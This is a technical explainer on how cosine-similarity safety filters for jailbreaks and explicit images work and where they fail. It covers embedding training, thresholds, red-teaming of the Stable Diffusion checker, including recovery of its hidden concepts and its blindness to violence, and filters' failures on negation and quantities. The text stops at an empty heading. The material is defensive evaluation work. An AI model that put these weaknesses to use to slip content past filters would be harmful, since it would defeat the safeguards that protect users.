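# How Far Cosine Similarity Can Be Trusted in Safety Classifiers

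## How a safety filter decides by cosine similarity

A similarity filter is a safety filter that compares each incoming text or image with stored examples of harmful content and blocks anything too close to one of them. A trained network, the embedding model, turns each input into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called an embedding. The filter then measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, usually by cosine similarity. Developers put such filters in front of chatbots to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to break its safety rules, and behind image generators to keep explicit pictures from reaching the user.

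### From text to embedding

An embedding model first splits a text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. For example, "jailbreaking" might become "jail", "break" and "ing". The model then passes the tokens through the layers of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, to produce one vector per token. Each vector depends on the neighbouring tokens, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan".

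A filter needs one vector for the whole text, which it gets from the token vectors by pooling. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) lists three methods: averaging all the token vectors (mean pooling), taking the vector of a dedicated summary token, and, less often, keeping the largest value in each position (max pooling). *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) instead used the vector of the last token for two language models that read from left to right. Suppose a text has three tokens with the vectors (1, 4), (3, 2) and (5, 0). Mean pooling gives (3, 2), max pooling gives (5, 4) and last-token pooling gives (5, 0). These vectors point in different directions, but the builder of a filter can seldom choose freely among the methods because an embedding model's training typically fixes its pooling method.

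Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a given model always produces the same count, however long the text is. The meaning of closeness between two embeddings depends on how the model was trained. As Baidya points out, a model that learned to put paraphrases close together will not necessarily put a question close to its correct answer.

### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

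cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose an input has the embedding (3, 4) and a stored example has the embedding (4, 3). Their dot product is the sum of the products of matching positions, 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector's length is the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives a cosine of 24 / 25 = 0.96, so the two vectors point in almost the same direction. Doubling the input to (6, 8) doubles both the dot product and the input's length, so the cosine stays at 0.96 because it depends only on direction. The input's cosine is 0 with (4, −3), which is at a right angle to it, and −0.96 with (−4, −3). Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, but unrelated texts often score well above 0 because their embeddings share a few directions.

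Most systems divide each embedding by its length before storing it. The vectors above become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their dot product, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, is their cosine similarity.

### The decision rule and its variants

Call the input's embedding x and the stored embeddings r₁ to r_N. Together the stored embeddings form the reference set. The filter scores the input by its closest match and blocks it when the score exceeds a threshold τ:

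s(x) = the largest of cos(x, r₁), …, cos(x, r_N); block if s(x) > τ

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a filter of this form, except that theirs also blocks prompts that score exactly τ. Their reference set holds 13,811 English jailbreak prompts. They started with 15,237 unsafe prompts from a public dataset, removed duplicate, very short and malformed prompts, and kept only those that at least one of two separate safety models also judged unsafe. They set τ to the value that caught the most unsafe prompts in a held-out sample while blocking at most 1% of the safe ones.

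Under this rule, one close match is enough to block an input, however far the input lies from all the other references. Adding a reference can therefore raise an input's score but never lower it. If τ stays fixed, each new reference either changes no decisions or makes the filter block more inputs, rightly or wrongly.

A variant that takes less computation averages the harmful examples into one vector, the centroid, and compares the input only with that. Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025) score prompts this way in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*. Their system uses the score to choose which standing instructions the chatbot receives, from mild guidance to strict refusal, rather than to block prompts outright.

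The centroid rule and the nearest-example rule can give opposite decisions. If the reference examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their centroid is (0.5, 0.5). With τ set at 0.9, an exact copy of the first example scores 1.0 by the nearest-example rule and is blocked, but it scores 0.71 by the centroid rule and gets through. The decisions reverse for an input at (1, 1), halfway between the examples, which scores 0.71 by the nearest-example rule and 1.0 by the centroid rule. The centroid rule therefore suits harmful content that forms one compact group, but it can miss an exact copy of an example when the examples are scattered.

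In the remaining variant, the references are embeddings of words or phrases that name what the filter should block, rather than embeddings of harmful examples. The best-known case is an image filter.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, with a safety checker whose design it had not documented. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the design from the public code. It runs in four steps:

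1. The generator makes an image from the user's prompt.
2. CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds both images and texts, turns the image into an embedding.
3. The checker computes the cosine between this embedding and each of 17 fixed vectors, one for each unwanted concept.
4. If any of the 17 cosines exceeds the threshold for its concept, the user gets a black image.

The checker compares the 17 text-derived vectors with image embeddings. This can work because CLIP's training places the embeddings of images near those of their captions, so the embedding of the word "nudity" should lie near the embeddings of nude pictures.

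In the code that Hugging Face (2023) published for the checker, the filter subtracts each concept's threshold from the image's cosine similarity to that concept, adds an adjustment that is normally zero, rounds to three decimals and flags the image if the result is positive. Three further "special care" vectors, which Rando and colleagues identified as descriptions of children, never flag an image by themselves. When an image exceeds the threshold for one of them, the adjustment for all 17 concepts becomes 0.01. For example, an image that scores 0.195 on a concept with a threshold of 0.200 normally passes (−0.005), but is flagged if it has also matched a special-care vector (+0.005). According to a comment in the code, a larger adjustment makes the filter stricter and blocks more harmless images. Despite its name, the code's `cosine_distance` function returns a similarity, so higher values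 mean closer.

People set the 17 thresholds by hand. A comment in Bumblebee, a software library with its own version of the checker, calls them "hand-engineered", and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5* model card uses the same word. According to the card, the developers hid the concepts' names to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The card also misleadingly describes the comparison as one of "class probability". The code computes cosines, and a cosine of 0.2 does not mean a 20% probability.

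Rando and colleagues recovered the hidden concept names by embedding lists of candidate words and comparing the embeddings with the stored vectors. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two nearly so. All 17 concerned nudity or sex. The checker had no reference for violence or gore and let such images through.

### Trained classifiers on embeddings

A developer can also train a classifier on the same embeddings. The developer labels each input harmful or harmless, then uses a learning method to find which parts of the embedding separate the two groups. Sahoo and colleagues did this for toxic comments with logistic regression, a standard method that learns a list of weights w and a constant b. The trained classifier flags an embedding z when w · z + b > 0. Their embeddings had length 1, as in many similarity filters, so normalised vectors don't show which method a system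 uses.

For such vectors, the cosine between z and a single reference r is r · z, and "block if r · z > τ" is the same as "block if r · z − τ > 0". This is the logistic regression rule with r in place of the learned weights and −τ in place of b. A classifier learns its weights from the contrast between harmful and harmless inputs, whereas a similarity filter takes them from an example of harm, including all the features of that example that are unrelated to harm.

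Suppose, as an artificial example, that the first number of an embedding tracks the topic and the second tracks harmful intent, and that the only reference is (0.8, 0.6). A harmless question on the same topic, (1, 0), has a cosine of 0.8 with the reference, while a harmful request on another topic, (0, 1), has a cosine of 0.6. Any threshold low enough to block the harmful request also blocks the harmless question. A classifier with the weights (0, 1) and the constant −0.5 ignores the topic and classifies both correctly. Real embeddings do not separate topic and intent so neatly, but training can still find the useful directions, and trained classifiers often do better than cosine on the same embeddings.

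For images, NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* is a trained counterpart to the Stable Diffusion checker. A neural network of about 20 megabytes takes normalised CLIP embeddings and returns a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (explicit). Although the scoring is trained, someone still has to choose the threshold. The default is 0.5, and NVIDIA advises users to review a sample of scores and calibrate the threshold themselves.

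### Why developers choose similarity

The main attraction is that the filter can be updated quickly. When a new jailbreak appears, the operator embeds it and adds it to the reference set, and the filter can recognise close variants at once. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, count fast search and updates without retraining among the method's advantages, but warn that it struggles with new attacks far from everything in the database.

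The filter that Alanova and colleagues built has 13,811 references of 1,024 numbers each, so scoring one input takes about 14 million multiplications, a trivial load for a modern processor. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that the alternative, asking a second language model to review each answer, can double the response time. Reference sets in the millions need an approximate index, which searches only part of the collection. Baidya notes that such an index will very likely return the true nearest neighbour but does not guarantee it. A filter built on one can therefore occasionally miss its best match.

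When a similarity filter blocks an input, the operator can also look up the stored example that triggered the block and delete it if the match doesn't make sense. A centroid can't be checked this way, because an average of many prompts can't be read as a prompt. The Stable Diffusion checker matched inputs to numbered concepts whose names were withheld.

Alanova and colleagues call their filter training-free, but they still needed labelled safe and unsafe prompts to choose the threshold.

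### Counting a filter's errors

Suppose a tester runs 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless inputs through a filter and counts the outcomes:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs the filter catches, here 80 / 100 = 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks, here 50 / 1,000 = 5%. A low false-positive rate can still mean many wrong blocks when most inputs are harmless. Of the 130 inputs this filter blocked, 50 were harmless.

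False positives can be hard to foresee. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and its safety checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false-positive rate but never reduce them. AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. For example, if three harmful inputs score 0.82, 0.74 and 0.61, and three harmless ones score 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, the harmful input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. The exception is 0.61 against 0.70. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

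### Ranking and threshold

AUC measures only how well a cosine score ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones. A score with a high AUC can still separate the two poorly at a fixed threshold, so a builder has to check both.

This can happen because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap. On one English benchmark, the filter of Alanova and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.829, meaning that an unsafe prompt outscored a safe one in about 83 of 100 random pairs. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, it caught only 25.6% of the unsafe prompts. AUC averages over all pairs, whereas a 1% limit puts the threshold among the highest-scoring safe prompts, and most unsafe prompts scored below it. A looser setting on the same benchmark caught 98.1% of the unsafe prompts but also blocked 80.1% of the safe ones.

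A single threshold can also fail because scores shift from one kind of input to another. For example, harmful short prompts might score 0.75 to 0.80 and harmless ones 0.60 to 0.65, while harmful long prompts score 0.55 to 0.58 and harmless ones 0.40 to 0.45. The AUC is 1 within each group, but a threshold of 0.70 misses every harmful long prompt, and a threshold of 0.50 blocks every harmless short one. Giving each group its own threshold solves this problem. If harmless inputs score higher than harmful ones within a group, no threshold can separate them, and the score itself has to change.

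## Choosing an embedding model whose cosines mean something

The cosine between two embeddings is informative only if the model's training determined it. In some models, training leaves the cosine undetermined, so two versions of the same model can make identical predictions and still give opposite cosines for the same pair of items. Anyone building a filter therefore needs to know how the embedding model was trained.

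### Models that leave the cosine undetermined

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proved this for a simple kind of recommender system. The system starts from a table X that records who watched what, with one row per user and one column per item, such as a film. It learns two matrices, A and B. The rows of XA are the user embeddings, and the rows of B are the item embeddings. The dot product of a user's embedding and an item's embedding predicts the user's interest in the item, so XABᵀ approximates X.

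Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting noise. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties:

- Joint penalty: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- Separate penalties: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries in a matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Under the joint penalty, A and B matter only through their product. If someone divides a column of A by 3 and multiplies the matching column of B by 3, the product stays the same, and so do the predictions and the penalty. Infinitely many pairs of matrices therefore solve the problem equally well, and they give different cosines. Take two items and one user:

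| | Items | User | Predictions | Cosine of the two items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| First axis stretched threefold | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Second axis stretched threefold | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

The items' cosines can make them look unrelated, similar or opposed, depending on a choice that doesn't affect any recommendation. Dividing the finished vectors by their lengths doesn't help, because the cosine already does that.

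The separate penalties remove this freedom. In the example, the squares of all the numbers in the user and item vectors add up to 9 in the original version, 21.4 in the second and 24.1 in the third, so the three versions no longer score equally. Steck and colleagues show that the solution is then unique except for rotations, which leave every cosine unchanged. They leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity.

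In the most extreme case they derive, each embedding has as many numbers as there are items. One permitted scaling then makes the cosine between any two different items zero without changing the model's recommendations. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters and learned embeddings of 50 numbers each. Three moderate scalings of the joint-penalty solution gave very different patterns of item cosines. They compared these patterns by eye because they knew of no good metric for semantic similarity. The simulation therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it does harm.

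### Label vectors in a softmax classifier

Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, proved a related result for softmax classifiers, a class that includes ordinary language models. A softmax classifier stores one vector g for each label. In a language model, the labels are the tokens it can produce next. The network turns an input x into a vector h, and the probability of label y is

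p(y | x) = exp(h · g_y) / Σⱼ exp(h · g_j)

where the sum runs over all labels. Adding the same vector c to every label vector adds h · c to every score. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so no probability changes. The cosines between label vectors do change, and Nielsen and Grivas prove that for two given label vectors there is always an equivalent model in which their cosine is 1 or −1.

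Adding the same vector to every label vector can change the cosine between two of them. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (−1, 0) to every label vector changes these two to (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Adding (−1, 3) instead changes them to (0, 4) and (0, 2), which have a cosine of 1.

Centring fixes this fault, because subtracting the average label vector from every label vector gives the same result whatever c someone added beforehand. However, *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) shows that labels with a low cosine can still have high probability for the same inputs, even after centring, and that fixing the vectors' lengths doesn't guarantee otherwise. Suppose a classifier has four labels with the vectors (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), which average to zero and each have length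 1. The first two have a cosine of −0.28, which suggests that they are somewhat opposed. Yet for an input with h = (10, 0), both score 6 and the other two score −6, so the model gives each of the first two a probability of almost exactly 50%.

Label vectors are fixed weights in the last layer of a classifier, while a sentence embedding is computed by the network from a text. The shifting argument fails for the computed vectors because adding c to every h changes the score of label y by c · g_y. This change differs from label to label, so the probabilities change. The theorem is a good reason not to compare two words by their output weights in a language model, but it does not show that a similarity filter's scores are arbitrary.

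### How far the recommender proof reaches

The proof by Steck and colleagues covers linear models with two separate sets of vectors, one of which can shrink while the other stretches. They conjecture that deep networks have similar or larger problems because developers often regularise different layers in different ways, but their paper does not test this.

Sentence-embedding models usually lack the second set of vectors. One network embeds both texts in a pair, so stretching an axis stretches it for both texts. In the example above, stretching the first axis threefold changes the dot product of the two items from 0 to 8, which would affect a training objective that compared the items directly. A sentence-embedding model is therefore unlikely to have the recommender's exact freedom to rescale axes without changing its training scores, even if it was trained on dot products. Training on dot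 products creates a different problem, because the training scores depend partly on vector length, which cosine similarity ignores.

### Contrastive training

Most current embedding models learn by contrastive training, which teaches a network to pick out the true partner of a text from a group of candidates. It works as follows:

1. The developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or two paraphrases.
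2. They draw a batch of pairs. For each text q, its partner d⁺ is the positive, and the partners of the other texts in the batch serve as negatives, d₁⁻ to d_k⁻.
3. The network embeds every text, and the training program computes the cosine of q with each candidate.
4. The program divides the cosines by a small number τ, the temperature (unrelated to a filter's threshold), and turns them into probabilities with a softmax.
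5. It adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the true partner, then repeats with a new batch.

The loss that training minimises, called InfoNCE, is

L = −log [ exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / ( exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(cos(q, dᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) found that cosine training worked best in their experiments at a temperature of 0.05, which multiplies each cosine by 20. Suppose the true partner has a cosine of 0.8 with q and two negatives have 0.6 and 0.3. Multiplying by 20 gives 16, 12 and 6, so the true partner gets a probability of 98% and the loss is 0.02. If the partner had 0.6 and the closer negative 0.8, the partner's probability would be 1.8% and the loss 4.0, and the next adjustment would raise the partner's cosine and lower the negative's.

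Because this loss uses cosines instead of raw dot products, stretching an axis on one side changes the loss even if the same axis is shrunk on the other side to compensate. In the recommender example, the user and the first item have a cosine of 0.95 in the original version and 0.79 after the first stretch, although their dot product is 3 in both. Rotating all the vectors together or changing the length of any one of them still doesn't change the loss, but neither operation affects the cosines.

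*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues, in reply to Steck and colleagues, that normalising has to happen inside training, because normalising afterwards keeps whatever stretch the optimiser settled on. That is right, but Bouhsine also claims to prove that forcing all item vectors to length 1 rules out any stretch, which is false for (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first axis by 1.26 and the second by 0.63 gives (0.89, 0.45) and (0.89, −0.45), which still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.6. With many items pointing in varied directions, no stretch keeps them all at length 1, so Bouhsine's conclusion should hold for the large collections on which developers train embedding models.

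Bouhsine also writes that the cosines of such models "reflect genuine semantic relationships", but this does not follow. Contrastive training ties the cosine to the pairs that the developers chose, and those pairs may have nothing to do with harmful intent.

The loss also doesn't fix the general level of the scores, because it depends only on the differences between cosines. Scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 give the same loss as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.0. Two well-trained models can therefore rank texts alike and still need very different thresholds. In *Semantic Textual Similarity*, part of the documentation of the widely used embedding library Sentence Transformers, the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gives a cosine of 0.89 for "The new movie is awesome" and "The new movie is so great", and −0.05 for "The new movie is awesome" and "A woman watches TV". Other models give unrelated texts far higher scores,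 so a threshold chosen for one model is meaningless for another.

Some training losses tie cosines to a scale. CosineSimilarityLoss, in the Sentence Transformers library, takes pairs that people have scored for similarity and by default minimises the squared difference between each pair's score and its cosine. According to the library's documentation, it seems to give a weaker training signal than newer losses that train only on how the pairs rank by similarity.

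### What vector length carries

In several kinds of model, the vector length that cosine ignores carries information that a filter could use.

The clearest theory concerns word vectors. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied a standard method that learns one fixed vector per word from the words around it. They found that the squared length of a word's vector encodes how informative the word is about its neighbours, measured by how much the distribution of words near it differs from the distribution in the whole text. Words that appear in many different contexts therefore have shorter vectors than words that appear in distinctive ones.

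In contrastive models, the length of an embedding can also indicate how familiar the input is. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to training. Cosine does not depend on length, so each training adjustment pushes a vector at right angles to itself, which lengthens it. For example, a step of 1 takes a vector of length 3 to length √10, or about 3.16. Vectors for inputs that resemble many training examples get more of these pushes. Draganov and colleagues trained image models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured vector lengths before normalisation. New photographs from the same classes had slightly shorter vectors than the training images, and photographs from CIFAR-100, a related set with other classes, had much shorter ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier was also more accurate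 on images with longer vectors.

For a safety filter, a short vector could be a sign that the input is unlike anything in the embedding model's training data, and that its cosines are less reliable. The experiments used images, so the builder of a text filter would have to check whether the pattern holds there. Using length this way also requires the unnormalised vector. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) reports that, as of April 2025, the embedding services of OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI returned vectors already scaled to length 1.

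Vector length does not seem to improve similarity scores when the two texts are of the same kind. Feng and Watanabe trained two text models with different scoring rules and compared the results with human ratings of sentence similarity. For the first model, the correlation was 0.788 with cosine and 0.784 with the dot product. For the second, it was 0.749 with cosine and 0.750 with the dot product. Length did help on a benchmark of document searches that require reasoning, where keeping the document vector's length while normalising the query raised the first model's ranking score from 7.4 to 12.7 out of 100. Feng and Watanabe conclude that cosine suits tasks in which the two texts are interchangeable, and that length helps when the texts play different roles.

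Comparing an incoming prompt with stored prompts is closer to the sentence task, which favours cosine. Using a fixed threshold also favours cosine. In a search, the length of the query vector multiplies every document's score equally, so it cannot change their order. But a filter applies the same threshold to different inputs. Under the dot product, doubling the length of an input's vector doubles its score against every reference and may push it over the threshold.

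Normalising only one side is even worse. Correlations on the sentence task fell to between 0.31 and 0.41 when Feng and Watanabe did this. An operator who normalises the stored references but forgets to normalise incoming prompts distorts the filter's scores in the same way.

### Reading a model's documentation

The safest choice is a model whose developers trained it using cosine similarity, on pairs like the ones the filter will compare. The filter should also use the same pooling and input prefix as in training. The model card, a description that developers publish with a model, usually has most of this information.

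**The loss.** The contrastive loss described above is also called InfoNCE or MultipleNegativesRankingLoss. Developers normally compute it on cosines, but the name alone is not enough to confirm this, because normalisation can be optional. For example, NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.loss.infonce*, part of a training library's documentation, describes a version that normalises by default but lets the developer switch this off. MarginMSELoss, another common loss, uses the dot product by default in Sentence Transformers.

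Sentence Transformers stores a model's similarity function under `similarity_fn_name` in `config_sentence_transformers.json`. An entry of "dot" is informative about training, but "cosine" may only be a default. If the developer set nothing, Sentence Transformers fills in "cosine" the first time someone asks for a similarity, and saving the model writes the current value to the file. A final Normalize module shows that the output has length 1, but not whether the developers had the module in place during training.

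Some models come in both forms. According to Sentence Transformers' *MSMARCO Models*, models tuned for the dot product produce embeddings of different lengths and "must be used with dot-product". They also tend to favour longer passages in a search, while normalised models favour shorter ones. Choosing the cosine version costs little. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* lists three models in both versions with their average scores on six search datasets:

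| Model | Dot-product version | Cosine version |
|---|---|---|
| multi-qa-mpnet-base | 57.60 | 57.46 |
| multi-qa-distilbert | 52.51 | 52.83 |
| multi-qa-MiniLM-L6 | 49.19 | 51.83 |

Model cards for this library usually list the model's modules, including the pooling method. Loading the model through the library applies the right method automatically. Someone who loads only the underlying transformer might average its token vectors even though it was trained to summarize the text in one particular token's vector.

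Developers train many embedding models with a short instruction, or prefix, before each text, such as "query: " or "passage: ", so inputs should carry the same prefix in use. For search, Sentence Transformers' *Usage* recommends separate functions, `encode_query()` and `encode_document()`, which add the right prefix if the model has one. A filter that matches prompts against stored prompts should normally give both the same prefix, because they are the same kind of text. If the references are descriptions of forbidden topics, the query and document prefixes may fit better. After any change of prefix, the operator has to embed the reference set again, because the old and new vectors are not comparable.

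### Raw hidden states

Some builders skip the embedding model and use hidden states, the vectors that an ordinary language model computes for each token when making its prediction. These need more care, because next-token training doesn't compare texts. The last hidden state h affects the output only through its dot products with the label vectors. Stretching an axis of every h and shrinking the same axis of every label vector by the same factor therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Steck and colleagues found the same freedom under the joint penalty. In practice, the optimiser and the penalties on the weights determine the scaling, regardless of which texts are alike.

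Hidden states also tend to give unrelated texts high cosines. Since no one trained the model to represent a whole text as one vector, its documentation can't specify which layer or pooling method to use. The builder has to choose both by testing on labelled harmful and harmless inputs.

Once you have those labels, training a classifier on the hidden states often makes more sense than computing cosines. If an axis is three times too long, logistic regression can give it a third of the weight and reach the same decisions, but cosine similarity has no weights to adjust.

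## Checking that closeness reflects intent and not only topic

Even when training has tied a model's cosines to pairs of related texts, a high cosine may only mean that two texts are about the same thing. Consider four short texts, invented for illustration:

- "How can I track my ex's phone without her noticing?"
- "How can I tell whether my ex is tracking my phone?"
- "Man jailed for secretly tracking his ex's phone"
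- "What's a discreet way to see where she goes each evening?"

The stalker's question about the phone shares its topic and most of its important words with a victim's request for help and with a news headline. It shares almost no words with the question about evenings, which has the same aim. A filter that stores the phone question as a reference should score the question about evenings higher than the request for help or the headline. The standard benchmarks for embedding models don't test for this.

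### What similarity benchmarks measure

To build a sentence-similarity benchmark, researchers collect pairs of sentences and ask people to rate how close the two are in meaning, often from 0 to 5. Baidya lists ten such datasets, including one of biomedical sentences. The tester then computes the cosine of each pair and checks whether the cosines put the pairs in the same order as the human ratings. The usual measure, as *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) describes it for the widely used benchmark collection MTEB, is Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

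ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's rank by cosine and its rank by human rating. Suppose people rate four pairs 5, 4, 2 and 0, and a model gives them cosines of 0.93, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75. The model has swapped the top two pairs, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a random order gives about 0. Leaderboards usually multiply the result by 100.

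The benchmark score depends only on the order of the cosines. Cosines of 0.60, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.10 would also give 0.8, so a builder can't use the score to decide where to put a threshold.

Current models score high. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) lists leaderboard scores of 84 to 87 on English similarity for several models with fewer than a billion parameters, and 70 to 77 on the multilingual version. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) names the larger Octen-Embedding-8B as the most robust choice for English. CLIP, whose embeddings the Stable Diffusion checker uses, is much weaker on text. *TextME* (2026) reports that it averages 68.3 on six English datasets, compared with 90.4 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

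English scores in the high 80s are already above what people achieve. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) had two people re-rate small samples from four English datasets and compared the new ratings with the originals. The people scored 83.1, and the best of 13 embedding models scored 88.5. The two raters' agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, so a model that gains another point may only be fitting the habits of the original raters. In Arabic, however, people scored 67.5 and the best model scored 40.9.

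A high score is weak evidence of intent because of how the rating scale is defined. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the bottom of the scale stands for texts on different topics, and that the scale has no clear place for a sentence and its negation. Two sentences on the same topic therefore receive some similarity even if they contradict each other. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calibrated the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 against human ratings and found that cosines above 0.5 corresponded to topical relatedness, a threshold that the stalker's question and the victim's question would both pass.

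### Negation, opposites and weakened instructions

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a component of a working AI agent system that was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It compared the embeddings of the original and the rewrite, and flagged the rewrite if their cosine fell below 0.60. It flagged none of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites Frias gave it. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.96 with the original.

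Part of the trouble was the threshold, since every altered instruction had a cosine of at least 0.83 and the component also approved all 15 faithful rewrites. But no threshold would have worked well. Even with one tuned on the test data, the average of the accuracies on altered and faithful rewrites was at most 0.573, and guessing gives 0.5. The table gives the AUC for ranking faithful rewrites above altered ones, in two separately written sets of instructions:

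| Change to the instruction | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Condition deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Values below 0.5 mean the altered instructions tended to be scored as more faithful than the faithful rewrites. The sets contain only 5 and 10 faithful rewrites, but the results for weakened obligations and changed quantities are too one-sided to dismiss.

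This happens partly because reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly every word. In texts that Frias compared, reversed instructions shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and fully reworded faithful ones shared about 6%. A score that follows wording will therefore rate the reversed instruction as closer to the original than the faithful one.

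To separate wording from meaning, Frias wrote four variants of each of 20 statements, covering every combination of same or opposite meaning and close or distant wording. Nine configurations of seven embedding models scored the resulting 80 pairs. Cosine distinguished close from distant wording almost perfectly when meaning was held fixed, with AUCs of 0.975 to 1.000, but its AUC for telling same from opposite meanings ranged from 0.440 to 0.815 when wording was held fixed.

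The choice of model matters a good deal. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest models, from the BGE and mxbai families, separated them with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. The shortened version of nomic-embed-text-v1.5 used in the tested component was near chance. Switching the component to the mxbai model didn't repair it, however, because real reversals and paraphrases don't share equally many words with the original. The best threshold also differed by a median of 0.26 between close and distant wording, and whoever sets a filter's threshold can't know in advance which it will receive. The ranking of individual models is uncertain because one person labelled all the pairs and each cell of the design had only ten.

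Models that embed text together with other media have the same weakness. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested how models that embed both sounds and descriptions of them handle negation in text. On a scale where an unrelated description scores 0 and a paraphrase scores 1, the affirmative version of a negated description scored an average of 1.07 across five versions of CLAP and 1.05 for the newer WAVE-7B. So a description of a missing sound was slightly closer to a description of that sound being present than to its own paraphrase.

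An embedding can still contain information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in a model that embeds images and texts, adding "not" to a concept moved the text's embedding by 31% of the vector's length. The shifts for different concepts had similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. A trained classifier could use that shared direction.

### Swapped roles and numbers

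"The guard threatened the prisoner" and "The prisoner threatened the guard" contain the same words, so a model that averaged one fixed vector per word would give them identical embeddings. A transformer can distinguish them by context, but the difference may be small. Recent evidence on this is thin. Frias points to PAWS, a 2019 dataset of sentence pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings, on which models failed until developers trained them on such pairs. *The Sound of Absence* has the closest recent measurement. Moving a negation from one sound to another left the cosine with the original at 0.70 for CLAP and 0.90 for WAVE-7B. Replacing a sound lowered it further, to 0.58 and 0.70.

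The evidence on numbers is much better. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, gave 24 embedding models short phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters" and checked whether the cosines followed the physical differences. Each test compared one quantity with two others, and a model was correct if it gave the nearer one the higher cosine. On average, the models got 68% of these comparisons right, compared with 50% for guessing. In two popular models, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike as strings of characters.

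The best model, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, scored 75%, followed by LaBSE with 73% and the older all-mpnet-base-v2 with 72%. The Qwen3 embedding models all scored between 69% and 70% whether they had 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters, so size didn't help. Opitz and Michail also fitted a linear model to the differences between embeddings, but this raised average accuracy on held-out phrases only from 67% to 68%. If a harmless question differs from a dangerous one only in a dose or a quantity, the filter needs another component that reads the number.

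### Harmful prompts and their harmless twins

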